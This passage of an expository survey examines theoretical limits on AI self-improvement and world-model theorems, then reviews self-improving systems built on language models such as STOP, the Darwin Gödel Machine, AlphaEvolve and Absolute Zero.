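Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for limits on computation. For a given limit, they look for the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the length of the model and the bits still needed to specify the data given the model's predictions. They call the length of this model epiplexity, and it measures the structure that a learner can extract within the limit. The remaining bits measure what still looks random to that learner.

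They tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off, that change step by step according to a simple rule. They trained language models to predict how a row would look after 48 steps. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the row has shifted sideways, and the models learned this quickly. Under rule 30, the results looked random and the models made no progress. Under rule 54, the models kept improving slowly as they found more structure. Each rule takes only eight bits to specify, so the large difference in what the models could learn came from what happened when the rules ran.

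The evidence for large gains in learnable structure comes from experiments like this one. The paper's theorem is much more modest. It shows only that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its length. Finzi and colleagues also caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will help with any particular task.

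AlphaZero is good evidence that a program can improve a great deal with no outside input and no common sense. But the rules of chess gave it a complete model of its world and an exact way to check results. More self-play would not teach it that human opponents get tired. Language models that write their own training problems have no complete rules for everyday life, but they start with what they learned from human text.

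A little outside information is sometimes enough. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example in which a program has to learn a rule that answers yes or no for every whole number. The program knows that the rule picks some of the number's last three binary digits and answers yes if an odd number of them are ones. There are eight such rules, and the program cannot work out by computation alone which one its teacher has in mind. If it asks about 1, 2 and 4, the three answers identify the rule, which then gives the answer for every other number. But if it asks about 3, 5 and 6, two rules may still fit, because the answer for 6 follows from the other two.

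The program can determine when to stop asking because it already has information about what kind of rule to expect. Lu proves that no general method can always work out when to stop from the code of an arbitrary set of candidate rules. He also proves that self-revision alone never lets a program solve problems that its original resources could not solve in principle. That theorem ignores running time, so it does not limit how much a program can improve in practice.

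### Limits on judging and understanding improvements

Yampolskiy includes a short argument that intentional recursive self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a problem, rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting could count as part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The mistake is to treat what a program could eventually do as something it can already do, which would make AlphaZero superhuman at chess before it had played a game.

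He is more convincing when he reviews the obstacles to recognizing an improvement. Rice's theorem, which rules out a perfect sense for program code, also rules out a test that can tell whether each possible program is intelligent. Schmidhuber replies that a machine with a finite life only has to deal with a limited number of events. But even for a limited set of tasks, it may be unclear which of two programs is better if one is stronger at chess and the other at poker. Small errors that do no immediate harm can also accumulate over many rewrites until they damage the program or its judgment of the next version.

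Löb's theorem creates a further difficulty for a program that relies on proofs. It implies that a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true, so it is hard for the program to justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Yampolskiy also describes a procrastination paradox, in which a program never makes a useful change because making it later always looks just as good.

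A program may also become too complex to understand itself, even if it could at first, just as a squirrel can't understand how its own brain works. Yampolskiy adds that a complete self-model would fill the program's memory and leave no room for the results. This rules out an exact simulation of the whole program from within, but a program can often improve one part without simulating the rest. The other limits he describes come from physics and from the problems themselves. Checkers, for example, has a perfect solution, so no amount of intelligence can improve on it.

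Yampolskiy also cites the No Free Lunch theorems, which state that no search method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. A seed therefore needs some information in advance about the problems it is likely to meet. The rules provide this for chess, but for everyday life it would include some common sense, such as the expectation that objects continue to exist, which Yudkowsky wanted to build in.

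### Hall and universal learning

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether there is a level of ability, which he called universality, at which a program can improve itself without limit. Human-level intelligence might not be enough, since a mind that can build its equal can't necessarily build something better. He also distinguished universality from speed. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person might read a book in a second and still be unable to learn anything a person couldn't.

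One of Hall's arguments against universality is that every known animal has a limit to what it can learn. Another is that half a century of learning programs, including Eurisko, had stopped making progress. He also considered the argument that all learning depends on a bias, meaning a tendency to expect some patterns over others. A strong bias makes learning faster but narrower, while a weak one makes it too slow for difficult problems.

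On the other side, Hall pointed out that evolution did not stop at single-celled life, although the number of possible organisms grew enormously with their complexity. He inferred that evolution must have some way of keeping its search manageable, which programmers might be able to copy. He also cited the prediction method AIXI relies on, which can in theory find any regularity in a sequence. No computer can carry out this method exactly, but he saw no barrier to better and better approximations.

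Hall found the argument from the scientific community most compelling. Individual scientists run out of time and get stuck in their assumptions, but others with different biases can take over, and he saw no upper limit to what they could learn together. He concluded that a community of AIs at the level of research scientists could improve without limit. Because this would take a whole community, he expected slower improvement than people who feared a sudden takeoff did.

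If Hall is right, a group of programs may overcome limits that would stop any one of them. But his main example, science, is not a closed loop, because scientists observe the world and do experiments. He mentions Alfred Wegener, whose proposal that continents drift met strong opposition from geologists. Most of them accepted the idea only decades later, after surveys of the ocean floor produced evidence they could not have obtained by reasoning about what they already knew.

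## Whether capable action requires a model of the world

Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to predict the effects of its actions and to plan backwards from its goals. Both abilities seem to require a world model. But a machine can also react directly to what it senses, which works very well for some tasks. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks thought this might be enough for intelligence in general. Others have tried to prove that a sufficiently capable agent needs a world model.

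### Brooks's robots

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that AI researchers were wrong to start with language and reasoning. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, but humans appeared only in the last few million years and writing in the last few thousand. He inferred that moving about and sensing a changing world is the hard part, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple for a creature that can already do this. The history of life doesn't clearly support his inference, since eyes evolved many times but human language, as far as anyone knows, evolved only once.

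A conventional robot of the time used its sensor readings to build a map, planned a route on the map and then moved. Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors without a central model. The lowest layer of his robot Allen moved it away from anything its sonar detected. The next layer picked a new random direction about every ten seconds. Another layer looked for distant places and steered towards them. It overrode the random directions, while the lowest layer kept avoiding obstacles.

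A later robot, Herbert, wandered around the laboratory's offices and collected drink cans from desks. Its arm began to search when it sensed that the wheels had stopped, and its hand closed when something came between its fingers. The part that drove the wheels sent the arm no signal that it had found a can. Herbert could always check the room again, so it didn't need to remember it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Brooks's phrase that the world is its own best model.

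This works only while everything that matters is within range of the sensors. Suppose a can is half full and its owner has gone to answer the phone. To know to leave the can alone, Herbert would have to take account of a person it can't see and of what she will do when she comes back, and sensing the desk more accurately would not help it do that.

Brooks's view was less extreme than his title suggests. Jordanous (2020), in a historical review also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later statement that a robot may contain "partial models of the world". Brooks rejected explicit representations of goals and the traditional schemes for representing the world. Toto, another robot from his laboratory, was also made of layers, but it remembered landmarks and could find its way back to them, so it had a small map.

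### The good regulator theorem

Two decades earlier, Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have proved that a good regulator must model the system it regulates. A regulator is anything that acts to keep a system's outcomes steady, such as a thermostat or an airport control tower. They concluded that a brain must model its environment to keep its owner alive efficiently. The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title, which people still repeat as a slogan.

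Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the same outcome nearly always occurs and zero when it always does. Suppose a thermostat can heat a room, cool it or do nothing, and the weather is either cold or hot. If the thermostat sometimes heats on cold days and sometimes does nothing, the room ends up at different temperatures. Producing the more common of these temperatures more often, in place of the other, lowers the entropy. A thermostat with the lowest possible entropy therefore always produces the same outcome in the same weather. If two actions lead to that outcome, the thermostat can drop one without raising the entropy. This leaves a rule that assigns one action to each kind of weather, such as "if cold, heat; if hot, cool".

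Conant and Ashby proved only that the simplest of the best regulators follows a rule of this kind, which they called a model because the regulator's actions correspond to the states of the system. But someone who knew only this rule could not work out how fast the room would cool if the heater broke. Richens and colleagues object that the rule may even assign the same action to every state. For example, in a deep cellar that stays at the same temperature all year, the simplest regulator does nothing whatever the weather, and by Conant and Ashby's definition its inaction is a model of the weather.

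Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a room always at −10 °C is as steady as one always at 20 °C. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some of the best regulators are not models, and called those "unnecessarily complex". One example would be a thermostat that tosses a coin to choose between two identical heaters. A post titled *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes John Wentworth's remark that theirs may be "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematics paper.

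Wentworth also tried to repair the good regulator theorem. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023), he argued that a regulator must build a real model if its information has to pass through a bottleneck. Suppose a program reads the sensors in a house at night, can keep only a short note, and learns in the morning whether it should warm the bedrooms, dry the laundry or save fuel. Because the best action depends on the goal, the program has to record what the sensors revealed about the house rather than an action. If there are enough possible goals, the shortest note that always allows the best choice describes how likely each state of the house is. The program needs this model because its goal can vary, so the argument doesn't apply to a thermostat with one fixed goal.

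### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind also relied on a variety of goals. They considered an agent in a world with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions to choose from, and makes the same choice whenever it has the same goal and history. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with a limited error.

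A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent with a failure rate of δ must have at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's chance of reaching any goal up to depth *n*. For example, if δ is 0.2 and the best agent succeeds half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time.

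Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can estimate the probability *P* of any transition from such an agent's choices alone. The estimate, *P̂*, satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose a program works with an unreliable test that passes 35 per cent of the time, and an observer wants to work out this figure from the program's choices. The observer gives the program a goal it can reach in two ways. It can press button A and then get at most *k* passes in 20 runs of the test, or press button B and then get more than *k*. When *k* is 6, the chance of more than six passes is 58 per cent, so a program that always makes the best choice presses B. When *k* is 7, the chance of at most seven passes is 60 per cent, so it presses A. The observer sees the choice switch at 7 and divides 7 by 20 to get 0.35.

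The estimate is exact in this case, but the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 0.11 at a depth of 41 (two steps for each of the 20 runs, plus one for pressing the button). With a failure rate of 0.5, the program might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.40, and the guaranteed limit on the error rises to 0.15. Using 2,000 runs instead of 20 cuts that limit to a tenth. So an agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if it can handle very long goals.

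The theorem doesn't apply to agents that look only one step ahead. An agent choosing which of two edits is more likely to make a test pass immediately will make the same choice whether the chances are 90 and 80 per cent or 20 and 10, so we can't infer either figure from its choice. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at goals like this while its choices put no limit on any single transition probability. Most of Herbert's reflexes were roughly of this kind.

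They also tested a version of their procedure on a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle longer goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell as the goals got longer, at the rate the theorem predicts. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. But a world with 20 states is tiny, and its random transitions don't resemble those of a software project or a kitchen.

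### What the theorem leaves open

The conference version of Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is closer than "need" to what the proof establishes. The proof shows that the agent's choices carry enough information to reconstruct the model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the agent consults a model when it plans. A robot made of layers could therefore satisfy the theorem without having a recognizable map, and Brooks could be right about how to build robots even if he was wrong about what a very capable robot must know.

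The theorem also depends on an unusual set of goals. Choosing between "at most seven passes" and "more than seven" is almost the same as answering a question about probability, so an agent that chooses well can be expected to know the answer. An agent's choices under ordinary goals may reveal much less. A fixed rule that assigns one of five actions to each of 20 states takes only about 46 bits to write down, while a complete description of such a world may need as many as 1,900 probabilities. *How much information does an optimal policy contain* examines the related case of a policy that is optimal for one reward function, and its result holds for every non-constant reward function.

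*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions and simplified the goals. It showed that an agent that makes some of its choices at random must also contain a model, provided its failure rate is below one half. Above one half, the agent could choose between A and B by coin toss every time and always have at least half the best agent's chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing about whether it had a model.

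In the simpler goals, the agent chooses between just two sequences. With the unreliable test, it might choose between one pass and two failures in a row. Two failures are more likely, at 42 per cent against 35, so the agent chooses them. If the alternative is three failures in a row, which has a 27 per cent chance, it chooses the single pass. We can infer from these two choices alone that the test passes between about 32 and 38 per cent of the time. Cifuentes proved that the error shrinks faster with longer sequences than in the original theorem, although his proof for these goals again assumes an agent that doesn't choose at random.

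He also extended the theorem to agents that can't fully see the state of the world. This extension is weaker than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the real states, so an agent may reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need any knowledge of the hidden world. In this proof, moving at random after the first choice is as good as any other strategy, because the agent has unlimited time. Cifuentes warns that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

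These results concern an agent that already succeeds at the goals it receives, so none of them requires the agent to have its model from the start. A seed could begin with a poor model, fail, and improve the model by experiment. Until the model improved, the seed would lack the reliability the theorem assumes, which matters most for goals it can attempt only once.

### Modelling code and modelling everything else

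The "world" in the theorem is whatever set of states the goals refer to, so it need not include everyday life. For a seed AI, it might at first be source code, tests and the computer that runs them. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term "world model" covers anything from predictors of what an action will do to models that generate video, and such a model need not capture every aspect of its environment.

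*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, had already proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for complete agents, where experiments take less money, effort and expertise than with robots. A seed in such an environment would edit files, compile them, run tests and restore earlier versions. It would need a model that predicts which edits will compile, which tests will pass, and how much time and memory the new version will use. These predictions would not require everyday physical knowledge, such as the fact that water runs out of a tipped glass.

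This environment also fits the theorem's assumptions fairly well. If the seed has backups, it can return to any earlier version, so a bad edit doesn't trap it. The hardware's rules don't change and are available in advance, as the Gödel machine's hardware axioms assume. So in one sense a seed can start with a nearly perfect world model, because it can predict what each machine instruction will do.

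That isn't enough to make it good at improving itself. A megabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8,388,608 possible states, so the seed can't list them all, and working through a long program one instruction at a time is no quicker than running it. To plan, it needs a coarser model, with rules such as "a larger cache makes lookups faster until memory runs out". Richens and colleagues show that capable agents have accurate predictions, but not how a seed could discover such rules. Under their theorem, an agent with limited goals can also ignore very unlikely transitions. An edit that corrupts the seed's memory once in a million runs could therefore pass every test and stay in the code for many generations.

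Moving to a different computer takes more knowledge. Suppose the seed's records show that high memory use and slow responses go together. As long as nothing else changes, it can use this pattern to plan, whichever causes the other. But to predict whether installing more memory will speed up its responses, it needs information about the cause. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same one, since an agent may need to know the direction of causation. This causal knowledge is still not everyday common sense, but a seed can't always get it by observing one machine.

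People become part of the seed's environment once they affect whether an edit counts as a success. If a programmer rejects one edit in three, the seed can treat this like the unreliable test and record the rejection rate. To reduce rejections, it has to identify what the rejected edits have in common. Perhaps one deleted customers' old addresses to save space, and another sent reminders at three in the morning. The code for both ran correctly, so recognizing what was wrong with them requires knowing that people may need an old address to trace a parcel and are usually asleep at three.

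Actions in this wider environment are also harder to undo. The seed can restore a deleted file, but it can't take back a message a customer has read. The theorem's assumption that every state can be reached from every other then fails, and the seed can no longer rely on trying an edit to see what happens.

In Yudkowsky's plan of 2000, Elisson was to use a small laboratory to develop nanotechnology, which would also have widened its environment. It would have needed to predict how molecules behave, and to know that samples may be contaminated, that labels may be wrong, and that a technician told to "leave it overnight" will probably come back around nine the next morning. Most of these facts are not chemistry, so a simulation of molecules would not contain them.

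Supply chains bring in even more people. While the seed only rearranges its own memory, it can treat the amount of memory as fixed. To get more, it has to predict that a supplier will want payment, that an order may take months, that customs may hold up a delivery, and that someone has to unpack and install the parts. It would have to plan around these delays as well as the hardware limits on its experiments. It could learn about them by placing orders and seeing what goes wrong, but each mistake might delay it by months. Reading would be much faster, because people have already written a great deal about how such things usually go.

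## Self-improving systems built on language models

A system built on a language model has done much of this reading before it starts to improve itself. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text by making it predict each next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before. Suppose a story contains the sentence "She knocked over the glass, so she went to get a cloth." If the model gives "ladder" a higher probability than "cloth", training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to make "cloth" more likely. Developers don't have to type in the fact that water runs out of a tipped glass, as someone working on Cyc would have done. The weights come to reflect this fact because it helps predict text.

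Two tests from 2019 give an idea of how much everyday knowledge a model picks up in this way. In HellaSwag, the model is given the start of an ordinary scene and has to choose the most plausible of four endings. WinoGrande's questions follow the pattern of an older puzzle: if the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large, what is too large? OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 95.3 per cent on HellaSwag, about as good as people, and 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande, where people get about 94. WinoGrande offers only two answers to each question, so a model that could work out three quarters of them and chose at random on the rest would also be expected to score 87.5 per cent. Both tests were public before GPT-4's training data ended, so that data may have included some of the questions. Choosing a plausible sentence is also easier than predicting the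 effects of one's own actions.

A system built on GPT-4 starts with a great deal of common sense, along with much of what people have written about programming and AI, which changes the question that divided Lenat and Yudkowsky. Experiments with such systems can test whether common sense is enough to start self-improvement and how much self-improvement adds to what the base model could already do, but they can't show what a seed without common sense would do.

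### A program that improves its own improver

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to rewrite a program that calls GPT-4. This program, the improver, takes a piece of code and a way to score it. The researchers wrote the first improver, which asks GPT-4 for several better versions of the code, scores them and returns the best.

An improver, a program that improves code, is itself code, so it can work on itself if there is a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues scored each improver by how well the code it produced performed on a practice task. In each round, the current improver prompted GPT-4 to write better improvers, scored them, and was replaced by the best one.

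The practice task is a harder version of Lu's example of a hidden rule about binary digits. The rule can use any of ten digits instead of three, which allows 1,024 possible rules instead of eight. Some of the answers the program learns from are also wrong. When GPT-4 rewrote the improver, it received the improver's code and a general description of the scoring, but not this task.

With the original improver, GPT-4 produced correct code 61 per cent of the time. Asking GPT-4 for a single improvement gave about 58 per cent, and a simple program that repeatedly built on the best answer so far gave 64 per cent. Average accuracy over five runs rose during the first three rounds, although an individual run could get worse from one round to the next.

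The researchers then took one of the better improvers after four rounds and used it on five other tasks without changing it further.

| New task | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a list of logical conditions | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network so as to cut the most links | 58.7% | 74.2% |
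| The practice task without wrong answers | 59.3% | 81.7% |

It did better on all five, though only slightly on the second. Because the researchers chose a good improver for this test, a typical one might transfer less well.

GPT-4 could draw on search methods described in its training data, whereas Eurisko had to discover them. GPT-4 most often proposed keeping a list of the best attempts so far and working on the top few. It also proposed breeding new solutions from old ones, and improving a long program one function at a time. Some of these ideas resembled methods for using language models that researchers published only after GPT-4's training data ended, but the underlying techniques were decades old.

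As with Eurisko's heuristic H59, a scoring mistake could make a useless change look like a great success. In an early version, a change to the layout of the predictions produced an accuracy of more than 1,000 per cent. For example, if 50 predictions are in a column and the 50 correct answers are in a row, the computer may compare every prediction with every answer, making 2,500 comparisons. If half of them match, the program divides 1,250 by 50 and reports an accuracy of 2,500 per cent.

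Zelikman and colleagues did not call the system full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4's weights, the practice task and the scoring method never changed. But the improver did help produce better improvers, which an optimizing compiler cannot do after its first round.

### What happened with weaker models

With weaker models, the same loop lowered the average score. Zelikman and colleagues ran it 25 times with GPT-3.5, and only three runs gained at least 3 per cent. With Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, the average fell more slowly, partly because many of its changes were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

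With the original improver, GPT-3.5 scored 65 per cent, four points more than GPT-4, mainly because GPT-4 tended to write elaborate solutions that ran out of time. But GPT-3.5 had trouble rewriting the improver. Its ideas were generally reasonable, but its code was often too simple or wrong.

One of its ideas was to make random replacements in a few lines of the code. If each line has a 2 per cent chance of damage, a ten-line solution stays intact about 82 per cent of the time, but a sixty-line improver only 30 per cent. Lenat had the same problem when Eurisko changed long pieces of Lisp. Sometimes most of GPT-3.5's changes were so harmful that the best-scoring improver was one that returned the original code unchanged, and progress stopped.

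A lack of common sense doesn't explain GPT-3.5's failure very well. In OpenAI's report, GPT-3.5 scored 81.6 per cent on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, only six points below GPT-4. The gap was much wider on a set of short programming problems, of which GPT-3.5 solved 48 per cent and GPT-4 solved 67. The two models differ in many other ways, and Zelikman and colleagues used a later version of GPT-3.5, so this is only weak evidence that a model can know a great deal about everyday life and still be too poor a programmer to improve its own improver.

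### A growing family of coding agents

The Self-Taught Optimizer kept only one improver at a time, so a bad change could spoil everything that came after it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead kept an archive of coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read files, edit them and run commands until it finishes a programming job. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but its agents test their changes instead of proving them useful.

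The first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. For example, the agents developed a tool that replaces a chosen piece of text, so they no longer had to rewrite a whole file to fix one line. They also began making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose the best.

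The system discards any new agent that can no longer edit code. It keeps the others, even if they do worse than their parents. This proved useful in the main experiment, where the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their own parents.

The verifier was a set of programming problems with tests that check whether a solution works. Testing was expensive, so each new agent first tried ten problems. Agents that could handle the basics tried 50 more, and only the most promising went on to a total of 200. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score on the full set from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

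Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions, and the full system did better than either. In one, the first agent made all the changes, like the puzzle program whose editor never changes. Scores rose early and then levelled off. The comparison with the full system is evidence that the improved agents were better at making improvements. The other version had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, and a poor change made later improvements harder.

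The argument that better scores lead to better self-improvement rests on the assumption that solving programming problems and editing one's own code take the same skills. This is plausible, but the Polyglot run supports it less directly, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the editing and OpenAI's o3-mini took the tests. A higher score meant that the agent's tools and instructions had become more useful to o3-mini, not necessarily that Claude had become better at changing them.

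The tools worked with other base models too. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the SWE-bench run and replaced its model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search. It solved 59.5 per cent of the problems, while the first agent solved 19 per cent with the same model. With o3-mini, the gain from the first agent to the best one was smaller, from 23 to 33 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's weights hadn't changed, so it must already have had much of the ability that the first agent's crude tools held back.

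Improvements transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than the reverse. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent.

In February 2026 OpenAI, which had selected the problems in SWE-bench Verified, audited the benchmark and concluded that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also found that at least 59.4 per cent of 138 problems that models often failed (about 82 of the full set of 500) had tests that reject correct solutions. These faults affected the first agent as well as its descendants, so they probably don't account for the whole rise from 20 to 50 per cent, but they make the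 exact figures less reliable.

Zhang and colleagues left the base model, the tests and the rules for choosing agents unchanged. They point out that an agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its base model, but they did not try this because training is expensive. Even without that training, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The best agent was roughly as good as the best hand-designed open-source agent, and worse than the best commercial ones.

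Later systems changed some of the parts that Zhang and colleagues had kept fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the success of its whole line of descendants. Suppose one agent solves 40 per cent of the problems and its descendants solve 35 per cent, while another solves 35 per cent and its descendants solve 50 per cent. The machine would rank the second agent higher, even though its own score is lower. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system named Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, and has improved in several domains.

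### Algorithms that a verifier selects

A language model can also look for improvements to programs other than the one that runs it. Alexander Novikov, Ngân Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described such a system, AlphaEvolve, in a 2025 technical report. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that scores each version. AlphaEvolve shows earlier versions and their scores to two of Google's language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, and asks for changes. Flash, the faster model, supplies many suggestions, while Pro supplies fewer but better ones. The evaluator runs each new version, and AlphaEvolve draws on the good ones in later requests.

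One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method takes 64 multiplications for two four-by-four grids. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the four-by-four case to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. A program can split a large grid into smaller ones and reduce the count at every level. For grids of 256 rows and columns, there are four levels, and the total is about 8 per cent lower than with Strassen's method.

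Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On two test problems, results were worse when AlphaEvolve could not build on earlier versions, when the requests contained less background, and when it used only a small language model.

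AlphaEvolve needs little common sense to search for better ways to multiply matrices, since a short program can count the multiplications and check whether the answer is right. People had already decided that fewer multiplications would be better and had written an evaluator to measure this. The general procedure works for many problems, but each new one needs its own evaluator, and a better way to multiply matrices doesn't help with a problem such as packing spheres.

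The process doesn't change Gemini's weights either. AlphaEvolve did speed up a piece of software used to train Gemini by 23 per cent, which shortened the total training time by about 1 per cent. But faster training doesn't by itself make the model better at proposing algorithms.

### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did change the model's weights, by training it on problems it had written itself. Each problem involves a short Python program, an input and an output. For example, the program might add up a list, with the input [2, 3] and the output 5. In one kind of problem, the model sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. In another, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that works, so [1, 4] is as good an answer as [2, 3]. In a third, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description,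 and has to write a program that also works on further examples.

The verifier is the software that runs Python. The model proposes a program and an input, and the verifier runs the program on that input to get the correct output, so no person has to write the questions or the answers. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky functions or give different results when run twice.

The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. It also gets a reward for setting a good problem, which depends on the fraction *s* of its own attempts that succeed:

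*reward for the problem = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.*

If the model solves a problem in two attempts out of eight, the problem earns 0.75. A problem that it always or never solves earns nothing, since it has little to learn from either. The formula favours the hardest problems that the model can sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. One success in eight attempts earns 0.875, and four successes earn 0.5. After each batch, training adjusts the weights to make the more successful problems and answers more likely.

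The researchers tried this with several base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama family. They measured the results by averaging scores on standard coding and mathematics tests. A "Coder" model is a version with extra training on programs.

| Base model | Number of weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
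| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

Most of the gain was in mathematics, even though all the training problems were about Python programs. The Coder model with 7 billion weights rose from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics and from 56.6 to 61.6 in coding. Similar models trained on coding problems chosen by people gained less than one point in mathematics on average.

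That Coder model's overall score of 50.4 was also higher than the 48.6 of the best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people. Several of those models still scored higher in mathematics, however. One trained on 484,000 such problems scored 45.8, while the Coder model scored 39.1. After training in the loop, the ordinary Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights scored 46.8 overall, almost the same as the 46.7 of the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. The loop was therefore a good substitute for problems chosen by people, but at this scale it did not take the models far beyond what other training could do.

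Zhao and colleagues also tested the ordinary model with 7 billion weights after removing parts of the method. It scored 43.3 when its only problems were to predict outputs, and 45.4 when it was rewarded only for solving problems and not for setting good ones. Most of the seven-point gain therefore came from practice at solving, and learning to set better problems added only 1.4 points. The two skills are hard to separate completely, because the model uses the same weights for both, and practice at solving may also make it better at setting problems.

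The model could not change the learning method, the reward formulas or the three kinds of problem. It also kept the same number of weights.

### Why zero data is not zero knowledge

The "zero" in the paper's title refers only to the last stage of training. Alibaba had already trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion words and pieces of words. Such a model is a very large seed by the standard of the information bound. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, 14,000 times the size of a one-megabyte program.

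Zhao and colleagues gave the loop one example to start from, a program that returns its input unchanged, though they say the base model could have started without it. A network with random weights could not have started without the example, because it would almost never produce a valid Python program for the verifier to reward.

The problems show that the model's knowledge came from text. In one, the model had to calculate the area of a triangle from the lengths of its sides, using Heron's formula. Python can carry out the calculation, but the model had learned the formula, and the reasons someone might want the area of a triangle, from text.

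What a model had already learned also affected how much it gained. The Coder models with 7 and 14 billion weights started with almost the same score, but the larger one gained three points more. The one with 3 billion weights seemed to stop improving on problems like those it trained on, while the larger ones kept improving past 200 training steps. GPT-3.5's starting score in the Self-Taught Optimizer was also a poor guide to how well the loop would work.

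Knowledge of programming seems to have been especially useful. The Coder model with 7 billion weights began 3.6 points behind the ordinary one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. This result partly supports Yudkowsky's idea that skill with code can help a seed improve at other things.

It's less clear what everyday knowledge contributed, because every base model in these experiments had a lot of it. To find out, researchers could train one base model on code and mathematics alone and another on the same material plus ordinary text, then run the same self-improvement loop on both. The two models would have to start out equally good at programming. Even the model trained only on code and mathematics would pick up some everyday knowledge, since programs contain comments in English and deal with things like shops, addresses and birthdays.

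### A proposed threshold for introspection

Language models know much less about themselves than about the world. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) suggest that this lack of self-knowledge is what limits the models' self-improvement. They compare the limit with a threshold that the mathematician John von Neumann proposed in the 1940s for machines that build other machines. He thought a machine below a certain complexity could build only machines simpler than itself, while one above it could build its equal or something better. His self-reproducing machine has a blueprint of itself, a part that copies the blueprint and a part that builds whatever the blueprint describes.

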